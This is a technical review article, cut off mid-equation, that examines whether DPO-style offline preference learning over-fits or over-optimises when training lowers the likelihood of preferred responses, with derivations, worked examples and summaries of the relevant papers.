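# Over-fitting and over-optimisation in offline preference learning when training lowers the likelihood of the data

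## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Offline preference learning trains a language model on a fixed collection of judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use it late in training, once the model can already follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful, safer or closer to a style that people like. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It is one of the direct alignment algorithms, which train the model on the judgements directly, without first building a separate model to score responses. DPO is no longer fashionable, but developers still use it. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, both open models from 2025, among the recent models trained with DPO, and he considers it a way to get a solid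 model, though not the best one.

DPO widens the gap between the probability of the better response and that of the worse one. Often even the better response becomes less likely, and the gap widens only because the worse response's probability falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) cites six papers from that year that had already reported both probabilities falling. Since the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, the lost probability must go to other responses, which nobody has judged. Many researchers suspect that this is how DPO over-fits, or how it spoils a model after too much training, but the question remains unsettled. In the current version (September 2026) of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert still writes that "the exact impact of this is not well known".

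### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt *x*, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"; many papers say "chosen" for preferred). The judge may be a person, but Lambert notes that in most of today's popular datasets it is a strong language model. The responses may come from the model being trained or from quite different models. The setting is offline because nobody samples and judges new responses once training has begun.

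A pair records an order and no score. To get from orders to scores, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

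Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 in reward raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward under this model.

The older route from pairs to a trained model, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. They then train the language model, which this literature calls the policy and writes as π, to produce responses that score well without straying too far from where it started:

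$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the trained model produces. It is large when the trained model often writes things that the reference model would hardly ever write. Averaging over the reference model's responses instead gives a different quantity, and the two can differ widely for the same pair of models. The coefficient β sets how heavily the KL divergence is penalised. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only near the responses on which it trained, and that without the penalty the trained model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

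DPO reaches the same objective without a reward model or reinforcement learning, in four steps.

1. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit under one average. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\big]$.
2. Moving the reward inside the logarithm leaves π divided by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. That denominator does not sum to one over all responses, so the derivation divides it by its sum, $Z(x)$. The expression is now a KL divergence between π and a proper distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on π. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore the reference model reweighted by reward: $\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.
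3. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$.
4. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for one prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of the ideal policy and taking the negative log-likelihood of the recorded judgements yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

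Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when training began. Their difference is the margin, *m*, and the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The cancellation in step 4 makes the method practical, because nobody can sum over every possible response. It also removes the only term that tied rewards to absolute probabilities.

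The original paper interprets the gradient as raising the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowering that of $y_l$ at each update, with a weight of $\sigma(-m)$ that is largest for pairs the model orders wrongly. On this interpretation, training should make the preferred response more likely.

### IPO and SLiC

Two other methods appear repeatedly in the evidence, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC). In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed that IPO, SLiC and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) compute the same margin and each apply a different convex function *f* to it.

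| Method | *f*(*m*) | *m* = 0 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^−m) | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.049 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The loss functions differ in how they treat pairs the model already orders correctly. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so if the model can order every training pair correctly, minimising the loss pushes the margins towards infinity. SLiC's loss stops falling once the margin reaches 1. IPO's loss rises again if the margin grows too large, which pulls the margin back.

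According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues proposed IPO after arguing that a separately trained reward model helps restrain the policy, and that without one DPO may settle on a policy that gives a single answer with near certainty. A drawback of IPO is that it sets the same target for all pairs, which, according to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), strengthens the training signal where two responses hardly differ and weakens it where one is clearly better. Published IPO coefficients are not always directly comparable, because the original formula sets the target for the raw difference of log-ratios at 1/(2τ), while the version of Tang and colleagues sets it at 1/β. A coefficient of 0.1 therefore means a target of 5 in the original and 10 in the later version.

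The template omits a term from the SLiC loss that rewards the model for keeping a target text likely. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used a loss with this term and no reference model. The target text was either a reference answer from the fine-tuning data or the best-ranked of several samples. Tang and colleagues set the term aside, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) also leaves it out of its formula. Results for "SLiC" in such comparisons therefore apply to a loss without the one term meant to keep some likelihood up.

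### A worked example

In an example with one preference pair and β = 0.1, the reference model assigns the preferred response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected response −52. After training, these fall to −60 and −92.

The implicit reward is 0.1 × (−60 + 50) = −1 for the preferred response and 0.1 × (−92 + 52) = −4 for the rejected one. The margin has risen from 0 to 3, which lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.049 and raises the implied chance that a judge would prefer $y_w$ from 50% to 95%. The loss depends only on the margin, so it fell even though training made the preferred response $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely.

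Suppose instead that training had ended at −45 and −77. The margin would again be 3, so the DPO loss would again be 0.049, even though the preferred response would be about 150 times *more* likely than at the start.

IPO would penalise the first outcome, but only because the margin overshot its target. If the rejected response's log-probability were −72 instead of −92, the margin would be exactly 1 and IPO's loss would be zero, even though training would still have made the preferred response 22,000 times less likely. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models* credits the squared loss with keeping the policy near the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the narrower claim that IPO constrains the ratio between the two responses but not how far each one moves from the reference model. For a single pair, the arithmetic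 supports the narrower claim.

The margin measures change from the reference model, so a model with a good margin can still favour the rejected response. If the reference model puts $y_w$ 15 log units below $y_l$, a model that meets IPO's target of 10 has zero loss but still puts $y_w$ 5 units below $y_l$. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that, in general, IPO ranks every pair correctly at zero loss only if the target exceeds the reference model's largest initial bias against a preferred response.

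### Displacement, over-fitting and over-optimisation

Razin and colleagues call the fall in the example likelihood displacement, which occurs when the training loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses both decrease. The definition covers only probabilities. They call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic when those responses are substantially worse.

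Over-fitting means that the fit to the training pairs improves while the fit to held-out pairs gets worse. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) provides a usable measure, the share of unseen pairs on which the margin has the wrong sign. The pair in the worked example would count as correct at any level of probability, so a model could show heavy displacement without over-fitting. The reverse can also happen, if a model memorises mislabelled pairs while its preferred responses become more likely.

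Over-optimisation occurs when the quantity being optimised keeps improving while the true quality of the model's outputs declines. The term comes from RLHF, where Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) traced the pattern in a reward-model experiment. Lambert distinguishes it from over-fitting, in which results on the same task differ between training and held-out data. An over-optimised model does get better at the stated objective, but that objective does not fully capture what people wanted. A model can rank held-out pairs well and still write poor answers, because it did not write the text in those pairs.

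This second idea needs adapting for DPO, which has no separate reward model whose score could rise. Rafailov and colleagues concede in the scaling-laws paper that the notion is not well defined for direct alignment algorithms. They measure quality by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge (GPT-4, in their case) prefers the model's output to a fixed alternative, and look for a decline as training moves the model further from the reference. The training loss or the margin can take the place of the reward model's score.

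The loss is a poor guide to quality, as an early case shows. When Zhao and colleagues trained a summariser directly on human-judged pairs written by other models, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer and never settled at a stable length. The loss curve therefore gave no indication of when to stop training. Training on ranked samples from the model itself did not cause this drift in length. The drift did limited damage, since a checkpoint picked with a ranking model still beat the human-written reference summaries 83% of the time according to that ranking model, compared with 86% for the best version trained on the model's own samples.

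The literature uses these terms inconsistently. The scaling-laws paper refers to "over-fitting phenomena" in its introduction but measures over-optimisation, and it treats over-fitting as the form that over-optimisation takes in supervised learning. In the IPO work, DPO "over-fits" when judgements are unanimous or nearly so and the margins on the training pairs keep growing despite the KL penalty. This may or may not hurt performance on held-out pairs. Shi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood over-optimisation" to mean a likelihood that is too high, which is close to the opposite of displacement.

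### The claim in four links

With the terms separated, the suspicion becomes a causal chain:

1. During training, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses fall.
2. The freed probability goes to unseen responses, meaning responses that appear in no preference pair for that prompt.
3. Those responses are worse than the preferred ones.
4. The quality of the model's output therefore declines.

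The chain of four links ends in over-optimisation. It would reach over-fitting in the strict sense only if misplaced probability also led to errors in ordering held-out pairs, and none of the links shows that it does.

The second link is partly true by arithmetic: if a prompt has only one pair and both responses lose probability, only unseen responses can gain it. For long responses, however, the amount is tiny. A log-probability of −50 is a probability of about 2 in 10²², so the model would almost never have produced that exact text anyway, and lowering its probability frees almost none for other responses. The link therefore matters for long responses only if probability also falls for many responses similar to the preferred one, such as paraphrases, which together hold enough probability to affect what the model writes. With one-word answers, a fall in the probability of the exact response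 can matter by itself, since a single word can hold most of the probability.

The third and fourth links are also separate questions. A bad response can be too improbable to appear in practice, and gains on some prompts can outweigh losses on others.

At least three other readings accept the first link but reject the causal chain. On one reading, the fall is expected and harmless. Developers have often already fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred responses, so almost any movement away from it will make them less likely. On another, the fall is a side effect of distance. Longer training or a smaller β moves the model further from the reference, and that distance causes the damage, while the likelihood of the preferred responses only indicates how far the model has moved. On the last, poor coverage causes both the fall and the decline. Preference pairs cover a tiny fraction of the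 responses a model could give, and the loss doesn't determine the probabilities of the rest, so preferred responses can lose probability and bad ones can gain it without either change causing the other.

These readings predict different results when developers keep the likelihood of the preferred responses from falling, for example by adding an NLL term, a loss that penalises the model when that likelihood drops. If the four-link claim is right, output quality should recover. If the fall is harmless, the term should bring no benefit and may hinder learning. If distance from the reference model causes the damage, the term should help only to the extent that it keeps the model closer to the reference. If the problem is coverage, the term should help less than adding data about the responses the model has begun to favour.

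## Theory: which policies the loss accepts

In the worked example, the preferred and rejected responses could end at log-probabilities of −60 and −92 or at −45 and −77, and the DPO loss was 0.049 either way. The same holds for any pair. Multiplying both probabilities by a factor *c* adds β log *c* to each implicit reward. The margin is the difference between the two rewards, so the addition cancels:

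$$\beta\log\frac{c\,\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{c\,\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

IPO and SLiC are functions of the same margin, so their losses don't change either. The only restriction on *c* is that the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. When *c* is below 1, the remaining probability goes to unseen responses. No term in the loss refers to those responses, so the loss is the same whether the probability goes to a good paraphrase or to gibberish.

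Richer data would remove this freedom. If comparisons linked every possible response to a prompt, directly or through a chain of other pairs, the loss could fix the ratio between any two responses' probabilities. Because the probabilities must sum to one, these ratios would determine all of them. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for unlimited data in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that introduced IPO. They show that IPO's loss then has a single minimum if the process supplying the compared responses can produce everything the reference model can. Real datasets usually have one or a few pairs per prompt. With one pair, the loss constrains the ratio between two responses' probabilities and leaves the probabilities of all other responses free.

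### Proposition 1 and the three-response example

Rafailov and colleagues turned this observation into a formal result in their scaling-laws paper. They adapted a proof from *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which applied a loss of the same form as DPO's to robot control.

The proof treats the trained model as one very long vector, *v* = log π − log π_ref, with an entry for every possible combination of prompt and response. Each preference pair becomes a row of a matrix *Q*. The row has +1 in the column of the preferred response, −1 in the column of the rejected one and 0 everywhere else, so multiplying it by *v* and by β gives the margin. The loss over the dataset is then

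$$\sum_i f\big(\beta\, q_i^{\top} v\big),$$

where *f* is the convex function that distinguishes DPO, IPO and SLiC. Any change *u* with *Qu* = 0 leaves every margin as it was. Such changes make up the null space of *Q*, and it is enormous, because *Q* has one row per pair but one column per possible response.

Proposition 1 needs two conditions. Some non-zero vector in the null space must involve only responses that appear in the data, and every prompt must have at least one response that does not appear there. The loss then has infinitely many minima that put probability on unseen responses. The proof constructs them:

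1. Start from a policy that minimises the loss. Choose a vector *u* from the null space that changes only responses in the data and lowers at least one of them.
2. Add *u* to the policy's log-probabilities. No margin changes, so the loss stays at its minimum, but at least one response in the data is now less likely.
3. The probabilities may no longer sum to one. Adjust one unseen response per prompt to restore the sum. No pair contains that response, so its column in *Q* is all zeros and the adjustment doesn't affect the loss.
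4. The result is a valid policy with the same loss. Varying the size of *u* gives infinitely many.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the proposition with one prompt, three possible responses and two contradictory judgements. One judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, and nobody has judged $y_3$. The DPO loss is log(1 + e^−m) + log(1 + e^m), which is lowest when the margin *m* is 0. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, a margin of zero means that the trained model does too. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) therefore both minimise the loss, even though the second always gives the response that nobody has judged.

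Strictly, (0, 0, 1) is a limit, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. *Contrastive Preference Learning* avoids the problem by using (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) would also work. At β = 0.1, a policy of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has a slightly higher average loss per judgement, 0.6937 instead of 0.6931, so by the training loss it is worse than a model that almost always answers with $y_3$.

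Any pair meets the condition on the null space, because adding the same amount to the log-probabilities of both its members, as in the scaling rule, is a change in the null space. Rafailov and colleagues call this condition the harder one to meet and say that conflicting preferences can meet it, but what the conflict adds is a minimum of the DPO loss at a finite margin. If the data held only the judgement for $y_1$, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew and would never reach its lower limit of zero, so the proof would have no minimising policy to start from. *Contrastive Preference Learning* gives the general rule that if $c_1$ judgements favour $y_1$ and $c_2$ favour $y_2$, the loss is lowest when the model's implied odds equal $c_1/c_2$. The implied reward becomes infinite when either count is zero. IPO has its minimum at a margin of 1 even for a single judgement, so for IPO the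 proposition holds without any conflict.

Training a separate reward model on the same judgements doesn't determine the reward of $y_3$ either. However, a direct alignment algorithm computes the implicit reward from the policy's own probabilities, so an arbitrary reward for $y_3$ also means an arbitrary probability of $y_3$.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* also offers a way to break ties between equally good solutions, using a modified loss that multiplies the rejected response's log-probability by a factor λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5 and both log-probabilities fall by 10, the preferred response's term falls by 10 but the rejected one's by only 5, so the margin between them falls by 5 and the loss rises. Among solutions whose margin is the same without λ, the modified loss is therefore lowest for the one that keeps the data most likely.

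### Near-unanimous judgements and IPO's finite target

The scaling rule concerns how much probability the two responses hold together. The argument for IPO concerns how they divide it.

Suppose everybody prefers *y* to *y′*. The Bradley-Terry model gives a preference probability of exactly 1 only when the difference in reward is infinite. The best policy reweights the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, so an infinite difference gives *y′* zero probability, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty, which is meant to keep the trained model near the reference model, therefore has no effect on where training ends up. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that the regularisation gets weaker as preferences become more deterministic.

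Unanimous labels are normal when each pair has few judgements. If 80% of people would prefer *y*, a dataset with one judgement per pair records a 100% preference for or against it. Even with three judgements, all three favour *y* about half the time. The data can therefore contain no sign of disagreement, and the fitted margin grows as if everyone had agreed.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced the problem to the way RLHF and DPO implicitly transform preference probabilities. In their general objective, the policy maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus a KL penalty with coefficient τ, where *p* is the probability that judges prefer its response to an alternative. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1−p)). This function has no upper limit, and raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to it as raising one from 50% to 91%. IPO uses Ψ(p)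 = p instead. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the gain from raising *p* is bounded and the KL penalty always has some effect. The resulting training loss is the squared loss, which has a finite target for the margin.

The difference is easy to calculate when a prompt has only two responses and the data compare them many times. At the optimum, DPO changes the log of the ratio π(y)/π(y′) by log(p/(1−p))/β relative to the reference model, while IPO changes it by (p − ½)/τ. With both coefficients at 0.1:

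| Share of judges who prefer *y* | Change under DPO | Change under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

The values in the DPO column are extreme well before they become infinite. When four in five judges share a preference, the correct optimum under DPO is a change of 13.9, which multiplies the ratio by about a million. IPO's largest possible change multiplies the ratio by about 150.

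Two-stage RLHF makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so it should have the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it usually avoids this because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits and gives finite scores where fitting the data exactly would require infinite ones. DPO lacks this regularisation, although stopping training early can replace some of it.

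IPO's target addresses runaway margins but doesn't change the scaling rule, so the preferred response in the worked example could lose probability even at zero IPO loss. The proof that IPO has a unique solution doesn't rule this out, because it assumes full coverage, which real data lack. Runaway margins also don't require a falling likelihood, because under DPO the margin can grow without bound while the preferred response's probability rises to nearly 1.

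*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens when the two problems combine. It assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for every response. Training can then reduce the DPO loss towards zero only by driving the probability of every rejected response to zero. The preferred responses need only keep some probability above zero. A model that gives each preferred response a probability of one in a billion, and all the remaining probability to responses outside the preference data, therefore achieves as low a loss as any other. A larger β slows the approach to such a solution but does not rule it out.

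Fisch and colleagues suggest viewing this as "a classic instance of overfitting", but one in which the model may almost never produce anything like the good responses it trained on. The result doesn't cover held-out pairs, however, so it doesn't establish over-fitting in the strict sense. Their assumptions are more realistic than they look, because preference datasets seldom judge the same pair more than a few times and language models have far more parameters than a dataset has pairs. But a language model does not have a separate parameter for each response, which strongly affects the policy that training reaches.

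### Gradient descent on a bag of words

Fisch and colleagues also analysed the course of training in a bag-of-words model, which is simple enough to solve by hand. The model has one score for each word in its vocabulary and ignores word order. A word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, and a response's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. All scores start at zero, and gradient descent minimises the DPO loss on a single pair of responses, each *n* words long.

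Every step moves the scores in the same direction, given by the difference in word counts between the preferred and the rejected response. Words that the preferred response uses more often gain, words that the rejected response uses more often lose, and words that both use equally often stay at zero. Two propositions follow:

- Proposition 2 states that an upper bound on the probability of the preferred response never rises during training, and that it falls at every step if the two responses differ in the counts of more than one word.
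- Proposition 3 identifies what overtakes it, namely a response made of a single word repeated *n* times. The word is the one with the largest surplus in the preferred response over the rejected one.

For example, suppose the vocabulary contains only "good", "bad" and "movie", judges prefer "good movie" to "bad movie", and β is 0.1. Training raises the score of "good", lowers the score of "bad" by the same amount and leaves the score of "movie" unchanged.

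| Score of "good" | "good movie" | "bad movie" | "good good" | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 16.3% | 2.2% | 44.3% | 0.598 |
| 2 | 10.2% | 0.2% | 75.1% | 0.513 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 0.01% | 90.3% | 0.437 |
| 5 | 0.7% | under 0.001% | 98.7% | 0.313 |

The loss improves in every row, and "good good", which no judge has seen, ends up with almost all the probability. The probability of the preferred response rises at first and collapses only later. Proposition 2 allows this because its upper bound starts at 100%, far above the actual probability. A developer who stopped at a score of 1 would see a model that had improved on the only pair in its data, although its most likely answer would already be nonsense.

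The likelihood of the preferred response falls fastest when the two responses are long and nearly identical, because only the few words that distinguish it gain probability. Fisch and colleagues conclude that no single stopping point suits a mixed dataset. Training long enough to learn from pairs with quite different responses would already have lowered the preferred response's likelihood too far in pairs with similar ones.

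In this model, "good" has a single score that applies at every position, so the model can't make "good" more likely as the first word without also making it more likely as the second. A real language model computes a new distribution for each word from the words before it, so it could in principle learn to write "good" and then "movie". The propositions show that ordinary gradient descent on the DPO loss can lead to a degenerate solution, but they don't establish how much of the effect would occur in a model that uses context.

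### Likelihood underdetermination and a proposed repair

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) named the scaling rule likelihood underdetermination and connects it to training with an informal argument. After pretraining and fine-tuning, a model gives sensible responses far higher probabilities than meaningless strings. Further training can easily erase this gap, because neural networks tend to forget earlier training when they learn something new. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, and its gradient fades once that difference is large, so nothing then pushes the log-probabilities themselves back up.

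Their main contribution is to locate where the loss becomes blind to these levels. They start from an idealised DPO loss that averages over all pairs of responses from some distribution μ, with the true preference probabilities as labels. This loss has the same gradient as a sum of two terms:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{B}(\tfrac12)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{B}(\sigma(r_\theta(y_1)-r_\theta(y_2)))\big)\Big]$$

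Here *s*(*y*) is the probability that *y* beats a random alternative, minus one half, and $r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. B(*q*) is a coin that lands heads with probability *q*. The left-hand term raises the probability of responses that win more often than they lose. The right-hand term is a regulariser that is zero only if all responses have the same implicit reward. If μ covers every response, this happens only when the trained model equals the reference model.

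Ordinary DPO estimates both terms from the labelled pairs alone. The regulariser then compares the two responses in a pair only with each other, so a fall in likelihood shared by both does not affect it. But the regulariser contains no preference labels, so developers can compute it on any responses. Guo and colleagues prove that with the full regulariser the optimal policy, if one exists, multiplies the probability of every unseen response by the same constant *C*. Responses that win more than they lose get a factor above *C*, and those that lose more than they win get a factor below it. For a prompt with a single pair, the preferred response must therefore become more likely. If its factor were 1 or less, all the other factors would be below 1 and the probabilities could not sum to one.

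A term over all possible responses is infeasible to compute, so in practice Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) groups all unlabelled responses to a prompt into a single "hyper response". The probability of the hyper response is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, and DPO already computes the probabilities of those. For preference pairs, PRO amounts to DPO with added artificial comparisons, each recording a tie between a labelled response and the hyper response.

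This shortcut works less well for long responses. Each has such a small probability that the lump holds practically 100% before and after training, so its implicit reward stays at zero. The invented ties therefore pull the implicit reward of each labelled response towards zero. That should stop the preferred response from sinking far, but it doesn't affect which unseen responses gain probability. Guo and colleagues concede that PRO does not distinguish between the members of the lump. They consider this tolerable because the lump's total probability is fixed and nearly all its members start out very unlikely. But a total fixed near 100% still lets probability shift widely among the members, so protection against harmful shifts has to come from how the network generalises.

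In their tests, PRO did make the preferred responses more likely. They trained Pythia-6.9B, an open model from 2023, on Anthropic's dialogue pairs with β = 0.1. Under DPO, the answers grew much longer during training and the win rate dropped sharply. Under PRO, both stayed near their values at the first evaluation. They also compared the methods on Mistral 7B, also from 2023, using the best β for each. PRO scored 6.06 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against DPO's 5.52, and 29.0% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, against DPO's 19.2%. DPO scored slightly higher on the science questions of the ARC benchmark, 61.8% to 61.3%.

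These results don't show that underdetermination caused the damage under DPO. PRO also ties the model more closely to the reference model, so distance from the reference could explain the gains equally well. Guo and colleagues also tested Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which they expected to be free of underdetermination because it learns from single responses labelled good or bad. Yet its average answer length rose from 114 to 236 during training, and its win rate fell by 6.6%.

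### The forward-KL defence

So far the theory allows the preferred response to lose probability without treating the loss as normal. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that it is normal, and that in the usual set-up the likelihood of preferred responses *should* fall. Their argument begins with responses that the reference model itself writes. The average implicit reward of these responses is

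$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big).$$

The KL divergence in this direction, opposite to that of the RLHF penalty, is called the forward KL. It is positive whenever the two models differ, so the average implicit reward starts at zero and is negative after any change. Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, and training changes these to ¼, ¼ and ½. The first answer's probability has halved and the third's has doubled, but the first counts twice as much in the average because the reference model gave it twice the probability. The mean log-probability therefore falls by 0.17.

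The argument extends from the reference model's responses to the preferred ones by relying on the usual fine-tuning on preferred responses before DPO, which the original DPO paper recommends. If this fine-tuning makes samples from the reference model resemble the preferred responses, the average implicit reward of the preferred responses is roughly −β times the forward KL, and it has to fall as the model learns.

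The weak point is the word "roughly". If $p_w$ is the distribution from which the preferred responses come, the exact relation is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_w\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_w\,\|\,\pi\big).$$

The defence treats $\mathrm{KL}(p_w\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as zero, which is correct only if fine-tuning reproduced the distribution of preferred responses perfectly. Otherwise, preferred responses can gain log-probability on average, as long as the trained model ends up closer to their distribution than the reference model was. The possible gain depends on where the pairs come from. When a judge picks the better of two samples from the reference model, no response can be more than twice as common among the winners as among all samples. The average log-probability of new preferred responses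 can then rise by at most log 2, or 0.69, however long they are, but it can fall without limit. The defence is therefore strong for pairs that the model generated itself, even without any fine-tuning on the winners, and much weaker when the preferred responses come from a different model whose writing the reference model has not learned to match.

Rafailov and colleagues tested how fine-tuning before preference training affects implicit rewards, using Pythia 2.8B and pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. When they fine-tuned first, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and the rejected summaries fell while the margin between them grew. When they skipped that step, the average implicit reward showed little trend and the preferred summaries stayed above zero, so they had become more likely than at the start. In a robot task with the loss from *Contrastive Preference Learning*, implicit rewards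 rose without prior fine-tuning.

The runs agree with the exact relation. They also show that training with the DPO loss does not always lower the likelihood of the preferred response, because the choice of reference model can prevent the fall. However, the runs used only one language model and one dataset, and the reported comparison covers implicit rewards but not the quality of the summaries.

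Even where its assumptions hold, the defence explains only the direction of the change. The formula is consistent with a fall in average log-probability of either 0.1 or 100. It also doesn't determine which responses become more likely. The forward KL grows whenever the trained model stops producing what the reference model used to produce, whether the new responses are better or worse. Rafailov and colleagues warn that with such a reference model DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data "in favor of extrapolated responses, which could cause over-fitting".

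### Whether training reaches the bad solutions

Apart from the bag-of-words propositions, the arguments against the loss describe which policies have the lowest loss and prove that some of them are bad. But training starts at a particular point and follows a particular path, so it may not reach those bad policies.

In the three-response example, full-batch gradient descent never moves the policy. DPO starts from the reference model, where every margin is zero, so the two contradictory judgements produce gradients of equal size in opposite directions, and these cancel. If the reference model gave the unseen response a probability of 20%, that probability stays at 20%, even though the policy (0, 0, 1) has the lowest possible loss.

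In the separate-parameter model of Fisch and colleagues, gradient descent makes the preferred response nearly certain, although the loss would also accept a policy that almost never produces it. Suppose there is one preference pair and one unseen response, each response has its own score, and all three are equally likely at the start. The gradient raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. Once both scores have moved by 1, the preferred response has a probability of 67%, the rejected one 9% and the unseen one 24%. With further training, the preferred response's probability approaches 100%.

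The bag-of-words model gives the opposite result because "good movie" and "good good" share a parameter, so training that favours one also favours the other. Language models also share parameters across all their outputs. Rafailov and colleagues saw probability move to unseen sequences when they trained a small recurrent network on a tree of choices, but no one could have predicted this from the proposition alone. It depends on how a weight change that makes one response more likely affects the likelihood of all the others, which the loss formula does not specify.

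## Theory: why both probabilities fall and what rises instead

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total, which gives the probabilities. A token's log-probability is therefore its logit minus the log of the total, and after a small update it has changed by

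$$\Delta\log\pi(i) = \Delta z_i - \sum_j \pi(j)\,\Delta z_j,$$

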